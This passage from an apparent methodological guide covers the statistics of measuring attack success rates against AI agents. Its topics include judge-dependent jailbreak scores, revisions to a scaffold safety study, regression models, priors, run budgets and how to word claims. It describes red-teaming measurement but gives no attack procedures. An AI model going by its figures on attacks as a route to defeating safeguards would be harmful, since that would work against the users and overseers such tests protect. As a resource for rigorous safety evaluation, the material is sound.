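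This was an easy case because a maths problem has one correct answer. A safety test of an agent adds tools, permissions, a simulated environment, an attacker and a judgement about harm, and evaluators can set up each of these differently. The three institutes found the cause only because they could compare their set-ups in detail. A reader with only the three published scores could not have told whether the model, the method or chance caused the difference.

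A team that repeats an attack exactly can still seem to refute the original result if it uses a different scorer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks that used languages with little online text had an average attack success rate of 96.0% when a program searched the responses for keywords, but 2.7% when a language model judged them with detailed instructions.

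### Two versions of *Safety Under Scaffolding*

Gringras's scaffold experiment shows how much a study can change even when its author preregisters the analysis and releases the data and code. The table compares the results published in February 2026 with the revised version published in October.

| Result | February | October |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the main analysis | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Loss with the map-reduce scaffold | 7.3 points | 7.3 points |
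| Generalizability coefficient, G (95% interval) | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) |
| Safe answers on BBQ, multiple choice | 83.0% | 94.3% |
| Safe answers on BBQ, open answers | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Gap between the two BBQ formats | 16.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Non-sycophantic answers without a scaffold | 29.2% | 33.8% |

The main result, the loss with map-reduce, did not change. The change in G came from removing faulty answers, since the October version still gives a G of 0.00 for the data before exclusions. Gringras removed 2,696 answers: 2,000 that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, 625 empty ones, 66 from GPT-5.2 stored with the wrong question, and five that the judge could not score.

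The answers from the wrong Gemini model probably explain most of the change. In February, Gemini 3 Pro appeared to resist sycophancy only 6.0% of the time, the lowest rate of the six models, although it did well on the other three benchmarks. A model that is near the top on some tests and last on another lowers G, because G measures how consistently the tests rank the models. Part of the contrast here arose because the results listed under one name came from two different models.

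Despite the change in G, neither version establishes whether a combined safety score is reliable, because both intervals start at zero and extend to values that would indicate good reliability. In February, Gringras wrote that no combined score achieved "non-zero measurement reliability", but the interval then reached 0.752. The October version omits that claim.

The change in the BBQ gap is harder to explain. The multiple-choice score is based on 600 answers and rose from 83.0% to 94.3%, so about 68 more answers were counted as safe. The results for open answers and for the other four tests in this experiment stayed the same to the last digit. This suggests that Gringras corrected the scoring of the BBQ answers and did not collect new ones, but the October version does not explain the change. A reader of the February version would have thought that the answer format affected measured bias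 more than three times as much as the October version shows.

Some claims also became weaker. In February, Gringras wrote that a separately preregistered experiment, with 18 checks and no failures, had confirmed the comparison of answer formats. The October version calls the experiment exploratory, though Gringras fixed its design before collecting data. It no longer gives an overall count of passed checks, and it states that several of the checks were audits by an AI agent without independent human review.

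Preregistration made many of these problems visible. Readers can compare the study with its plan, and the October version lists nine differences between the two, four of them since resolved. One is a configuration error that limited answers with scaffolds to 1,024 tokens (units of text) instead of the planned 2,048. Of the 625 empty answers, 519 had reached the output limit, so a higher limit might have prevented some of them. Gringras also reported failed predictions, such as that scaffolds would not affect TruthfulQA, and wrote that preregistration made it impossible to quietly rearrange the results afterwards.

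But registering a plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it or that the software works. Gringras had registered a language model as the judge of refusals, yet an early version of the paper identified them by keywords. The plan for the follow-up on review instructions called for new questions, but all 600 were already in the main dataset. The analysis also omitted the registered statistical tests and counted failed answers that the plan excluded, so Gringras presents the follow-up's results as descriptive.

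Trying many reasonable analyses did not reveal the scoring errors either. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, the software left out the answer options for BBQ, so the models could never choose "unknown", and the resulting scores looked like a dramatic increase in bias. Every analysis of those scores would have shown the same false effect. Gringras found the mistake by reading the exact text that the models received.

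With open data and code, others can look for such errors and rescore the saved answers without running the models again. But rerunning the code would repeat any mistake in how Gringras collected the data. Gringras built most of the software with one of the tested models, and asks an independent team to repeat the study with software developed using a different model. Even a successful repeat would cover only the same six models and three simple scaffolds.

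## Designing a comparison that supports its claim

An evaluator who writes down the claim before testing can use it to determine which systems, scenarios and attacks the test needs. Many teams instead test the agents they can get, then look for the broadest claim the scores seem to support.

### From the claim to the design

To support a claim that one email assistant is safer than another, an evaluator needs to test those two products in the versions and settings that customers get. Both should face the same scenarios, and attackers should get the same number of searches against each, with the same budget per search. Testing both in the same week limits the effect of updates. The evaluator doesn't need to test other base models or scaffolds, because the claim isn't about why one product is safer.

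A claim that one scaffold is safer than another attributes the difference to the scaffold, so both scaffolds have to run the same several base models. With a single base model, the result may show only that this model works unusually well with one scaffold. Likewise, a study that claims a defence works has to test the same several base models with and without it.

A claim about a class, such as browser agents, needs a list of the class's members on a stated date and a rule for drawing from the list. The rule should also cover agents that turn out to be untestable. Replacing them with agents that are easier to test shifts the sample back towards famous and accessible products, so it is safer to report them as missing. If the evaluator draws ten agents, can test seven, and finds an average attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, the average for all ten lies between 14% and 44%, because the other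 three could have any rate from 0 to 100%.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the tested questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on similar questions. The two need different confidence intervals, and the same is true for attack success rates. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it counts differences in difficulty between questions as error, even though the questions are fixed.

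In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Many evaluators would treat a model's 495 runs as independent. For the typical model, doing so produced an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about similar problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about these 99.

NIST recommends considering a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), a type of regression that can handle yes-or-no outcomes and several sources of variation. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about the data, which evaluators can only partly check.

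A GLMM also shows where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, word problems about small tables and logical arguments to check. Scores on the word problems varied more from question to question, while scores on the arguments varied more between repeated answers to the same question. An evaluator with money left over would therefore gain more by adding new word problems and by rerunning the existing arguments.

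### A regression for attack results

For a test in which several base models run in several scaffolds, the evaluator can score each run as 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. If p is the probability of success, a suitable GLMM is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + uₛ + vᵢⱼₛ + wᵢⱼₛₐ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the terms on the right add up to. Those terms are:

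- μ, αᵢ, βⱼ and γᵢⱼ, the average, the effects of base model i and scaffold j, and their interaction, as in the earlier formula for a score;
- uₛ, the difficulty of scenario s for all systems, which largely cancels when systems face the same scenarios;
- vᵢⱼₛ, the extra vulnerability of one system in one scenario, which doesn't cancel;
- wᵢⱼₛₐ, the luck of attack search a against that system in that scenario.

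Run-to-run variation needs no separate term, because the outcome is still random once p is fixed. If the evaluator uses the same people or attack methods on every system, they should add a term for each attacker and another for how well that attacker's approach suits each system. Repeating one method with new seeds gives no information about that second term.

The evaluator treats α and β as fixed effects if the claim concerns only the tested base models and scaffolds. The terms for scenario and search are random effects, so the regression estimates how widely they vary.

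On this scale, no interaction means that a scaffold multiplies the odds of a successful attack by the same factor for every base model. A scaffold change that lowers one model's ASR from 50% to 27% would then lower another's from 5% to 2%, so an interaction measured in percentage points can disappear when measured in odds. The interaction in the HarnessRisk table remains when measured in odds, since moving from Nanobot to OpenClaw multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 8.4 for GLM-5.2 and by only 1.2 for MiniMax M3.

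Leaving a term out of a regression assumes that its effect is zero. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses a regression with terms for eight models and four scaffolds, and finds that the range across models is 5.2 times the range across scaffolds. The regression has no interaction term, so it can't show whether some scaffolds suit particular models.

Ignoring how an effect varies between groups can also produce false findings. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated plants on two to eight mountains, where temperature affected growth differently on each mountain but had no effect on average. A regression that ignored the mountains gave a significant average effect in about 20% of the simulations, and in about 80% when the mountains differed more. An evaluator who tests a defence on a few base models and ignores the variation between them runs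 the same risk.

### Partial pooling and HiBayES

With 12 systems, an evaluator could estimate each one separately, which is noisy, or pool them all, which hides their differences. *Partial pooling* is a compromise in which each estimate moves towards what the other systems predict, and moves further when the system's own data are weak. The fraction of its deviation that a system keeps is

true variance/(true variance + error variance)

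For example, the average effects of base model and scaffold predict an attack success rate of 42% for GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw, but the measured rate was 54.7%. With 128 scenarios, the error variance is about 12 and the interaction variance about 127 (in squared percentage points), so the estimate includes 91% of the gap between the predicted and measured rates, which puts it at 54%. With only ten scenarios, the error variance would be about 150, and the same measured rate would give an estimate of 48%.

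Partial pooling lowers the average error over many systems, but it can make an unusually dangerous system look more ordinary. It also assumes that nothing known in advance sets the systems apart. If one product runs without safeguards, the evaluator shouldn't pull its score towards the scores of products that have them.

*HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a framework and software package for this kind of analysis. It combines regressions like the one above with Bayesian estimation, which starts from a *prior* (how plausible each value is before seeing the data) and updates it with the results. It also compares how well different regressions would predict new data.

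*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) analyses 11,650 results from four models on GAIA's 165 research tasks. On most tasks, the agents either always succeeded or always failed. A regression that allowed for additional variation in success probability fitted these results better than one that did not. The term vᵢⱼₛ allows for such variation in the regression for attacks.

Luettgau and colleagues treat two systems as equivalent if one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe for comparing agents because a system tested on very few scenarios has such a wide interval that it could count as equivalent to a much safer system. The two one-sided tests described earlier avoid this problem.

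### One set of scores, five answers

The regression has to use the tested scaffolds to estimate how much scaffolds vary in general, and three or four are too few to do this well. In the HarnessRisk table, the average ASRs of the three scaffolds are 55.2%, 33.0% and 42.4%, each with a standard error of about 5.9 points from the interaction. The table below shows the results of using common methods to estimate the standard deviation (SD) between scaffolds in general from these numbers. For the Bayesian methods, the estimate is the posterior median.

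| Method | Estimated SD (points) | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 6.9 | – |
| Restricted maximum likelihood | 9.5 | – |
| Bayesian, half-normal prior with scale 10 | 8 | 21 |
| Bayesian, half-Cauchy prior with scale 25 | 12 | 53 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 20 | over 400 |

The half-normal prior makes an SD above 20 points unlikely. The half-Cauchy prior gives large values more probability, and the flat prior makes all values equally plausible. The flat prior's upper limit is impossible, because success rates between 0 and 100% can't have an SD above 50 points.

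In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) found the same problem in data on coaching for school tests. A flat prior worked well with eight schools but gave absurdly large values with three. Gelman suggests a prior such as the half-Cauchy when there are fewer than about five groups. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, favors the half-normal.

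In the mountain simulations, methods without priors often estimated the variation between mountains as exactly zero when there were few mountains. Maximum likelihood did so more often than restricted maximum likelihood. Oberpriller and colleagues recommend treating the groups as fixed effects when the estimate is zero, and planning studies with at least eight groups.

A prior can also be too strong. In one HiBayES example, the prior for the spread between models makes values above 0.2 on the log-odds scale unlikely. Near a 50% success rate, 0.2 is about five percentage points. This prior has little effect when each model has thousands of answers. But for systems with an ASR of about 30% on 50 scenarios each, a spread of 0.2 would shrink any observed difference between them by about 70%. An evaluator with few systems should therefore repeat the analysis with another reasonable prior and report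 both results.

A prior cannot replace a comparison that the evaluator did not run. Suppose two products, each with its own base model and scaffold, differ by 20 points with negligible error. The data determine only this total, so how a Bayesian regression divides it among base models, scaffolds and their interaction depends on the evaluator's priors. If the prior SDs are 15 points for base models and 10 each for scaffolds and interactions, the regression attributes 10.6 points to the base models, 4.7 to the scaffolds and 4.7 to the interaction. If the SDs for base models and scaffolds are swapped, it attributes 4.7 points to the base models and 10.6 to the scaffolds.

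### A plan with 6,000 runs

An evaluator might test four base models, each in three scaffolds, on 50 scenarios. For each of the 12 resulting systems, the evaluator searches twice for an attack in each scenario and runs each resulting attack five times, which gives 4 × 3 × 50 × 2 × 5 = 6,000 scored runs. The score is the share of these runs in which the attack succeeds.

If attacks succeed about 30% of the time, a single result has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7, or 2,100 in squared percentage points. Assume that 500 of this comes from difficulty that all systems share, 400 from how a scenario suits a particular system, 400 from the luck of the search and 800 from run-to-run variation. The shared difficulty cancels in a comparison, so the error variance of each system's score is

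400/50 + 400/(50 × 2) + 800/(50 × 2 × 5) = 8 + 4 + 1.6 = 13.6

The difference between two products has a standard error of √(2 × 13.6) = 5.2 points and a 95% interval of ±10.2 points. Averaging each scaffold over the four base models halves the interval to ±5.1, provided that systems using the same scaffold don't share weaknesses.

A claim that extends to other base models also has to include the interaction. If its SD is 10 points, a little less than in HarnessRisk, it adds 2 × 10²/4 = 50 to the variance, and the interval widens to ±18.4. (The multiplier is now 2.45, because the evaluator has to estimate the interaction from only 12 systems.)

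The table compares this plan with four others that also use 6,000 scored runs.

| Plan | Attack searches | Two products | Two scaffolds, tested base models | Two scaffolds, similar base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,200 | ±10.2 | ±5.1 | ±18.4 |
| 125 scenarios, two runs per attack | 3,000 | ±7.0 | ±3.5 | ±17.8 |
| Five searches, two runs per attack | 3,000 | ±9.3 | ±4.6 | ±18.2 |
| Ten base models, two runs per attack | 3,000 | ±11.1 | ±3.5 | ±10.1 |
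| 100 scenarios, one search each | 1,200 | ±8.6 | ±4.3 | ±18.1 |

More scenarios help most when the claim is about two products, but if it extends to other base models, only testing more of those helps much. Extra reruns achieve little, since even an unlimited number in the original plan would narrow the interval for two products only from ±10.2 to ±9.6. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a pilot to find the most erratic tasks and gives them most of the remaining runs, but this method would be of little use here for the same reason.

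The searches also run the agent, so they add to the total number of runs. At 100 runs per search, they add 120,000 runs to the original plan and 300,000 to the plans with 3,000 searches. The last plan in the table is then the best choice for comparing two products, since it improves on the original without adding searches. It does require 50 more scenarios, and with only one search per scenario, the evaluator can't measure how much luck affects a search.

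Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of reruns when new problems are expensive:

R = √[(variance within a problem × cost of a new problem)/(variance between problems × cost of a run)]

With one search per scenario, the variance between scenarios is 400 + 400 = 800, equal to the variance within them. If preparing each scenario for a system takes 100 runs of searching, the best number of reruns is √100 = 10. With the same total number of runs, the interval would be only 2% wider with five reruns per scenario and 12% wider with two. On their own benchmark, where outcomes were much more consistent, unlimited reruns would have narrowed the typical interval by only 14%. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to measure both variances before choosing the number of reruns.

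The calculation so far assumes a perfect judge. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, Messing found that using three judges and three prompt wordings, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination, with more wordings and eight repetitions, would cost 120 times as much as the basic design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

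### When a vendor's scaffold runs only its own model

Some cells of a crossed design may be impossible to fill. If a vendor's scaffold accepts only that vendor's base model, βⱼ and γᵢⱼ always occur together, and the evaluator can estimate only their sum.

An evaluator can compare two vendors' models by running both in the same scaffold, separate from either vendor's own. Running each model in its vendor's scaffold as well shows how much it gains or loses there. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of coding ability, made this second comparison for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, running each in its vendor's own software and in another scaffold. Neither comparison shows how Claude would behave in OpenAI's scaffold.

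A statistical model can estimate the score for the empty cell by assuming that the missing interaction resembles the observed ones. Hardy and colleagues make a similar assumption for scaffolds that ran on only one benchmark, and note that the data provide less information about these scaffolds' effects than about those of shared scaffolds. If interactions have an SD of 10 points, the estimate for an untested pair is uncertain by about ±20 points even when everything else is known exactly. Evaluators should label this estimate as a prediction and keep it out of the table of measured scores.

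Adapting the scaffold to accept another company's model is also risky, because the adapted version may behave differently from the product. It is often better to drop the claim about scaffolds and compare the finished products.

### What a report must state

Readers can judge how far a result reaches only if the report includes the following:

- *Versions.* The exact base model and scaffold, and the dates of the tests.
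- *Settings.* The system prompt, tools, permissions, reasoning effort and temperature, and which parts of the task the scaffold does by itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a standard "Harness Card" for disclosing the scaffold.
- *Selection.* How the evaluator chose the systems and scenarios, including any that were tried and dropped.
- *Attempts.* The number of searches, the budget of each, and whether the score counts attempts, attacks or scenarios.
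- *Judge errors.* How often the judge misses successful attacks and raises false alarms on each system, and how many human labels these rates come from.
- *Exclusions.* The number of crashed, unreadable or discarded runs for each system, and whether the ranking changes if they count as safe or unsafe.
- *Intervals.* The sources of variation that each interval includes, and any priors.

The way tasks are selected can change what an average score means. *Harness or Model?* oversampled tasks on which the two vendors' products had disagreed. This makes differences easier to study, but the average scores don't describe performance on ordinary tasks.

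A comparison needs to state which sources of error its intervals cover, because a narrow interval may leave out the largest one. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard gives intervals that reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks. By those intervals, 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other differ. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and for interactions between model and scaffold, none of the pairs differed.

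Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that tests on uncorrected judge scores can produce too many false positives even when the judge's agreement with human raters is high. Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, which in its simplest form adds the average difference between verdicts (human minus judge) in a labelled sample to the judge's overall score. If the judge's ASR is 30% over all runs, but it flags 31 of 100 labelled runs where people flag 25, the corrected ASR is 24%. The labelled runs should be a random sample from the system being tested, and Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics with fewer than 15 of them.

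Publishing the verdict on every run lets others recalculate the intervals for a different claim. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation needs such item-level data.

### Narrowing the claim to fit the budget

One objection is that few teams can afford all this. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. Even at $2 per run, the original 6,000-run plan would cost about $250,000 with its searches.

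Much of that cost comes from making the claim broad. An evaluator who only wants to compare two products could use 50 scenarios, two searches and two runs per attack. This design takes 400 scored runs and 200 searches, costs about $41,000, and gives an interval of ±11 points, almost as narrow as the full plan's. Replaying a fixed list of known attacks would cost under $1,000, but the claim could then cover only those attacks.

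A team that can't afford even this can still publish what it found, as long as the wording fits the evidence.

| Evidence | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Two products, same scenarios, interval from 3 to 23 points | "On scenarios like these, this attack method succeeded less often against A than against B." | "A is safer than B." |
| Two scaffolds, each with the same four base models | "Averaged over these four base models, attacks succeeded less often in scaffold X." | "Scaffold X makes agents safer." |
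| Two products that share neither base model nor scaffold | "Product A resisted more attacks than product B." | "A's base model is safer." |
| No significant difference, interval from −12 to 16 points | "The test could not establish which is safer, and a gap of more than ten points remains possible." | "The two are equally safe." |
| Successful attacks on five well-known agents | "All five agents are vulnerable to this attack." | "AI agents are vulnerable to this attack." |
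| Random sample from a dated list of browser agents | "The average for the agents on this list is between 20% and 42%." | "Browser agents fail about 31% of the time." |
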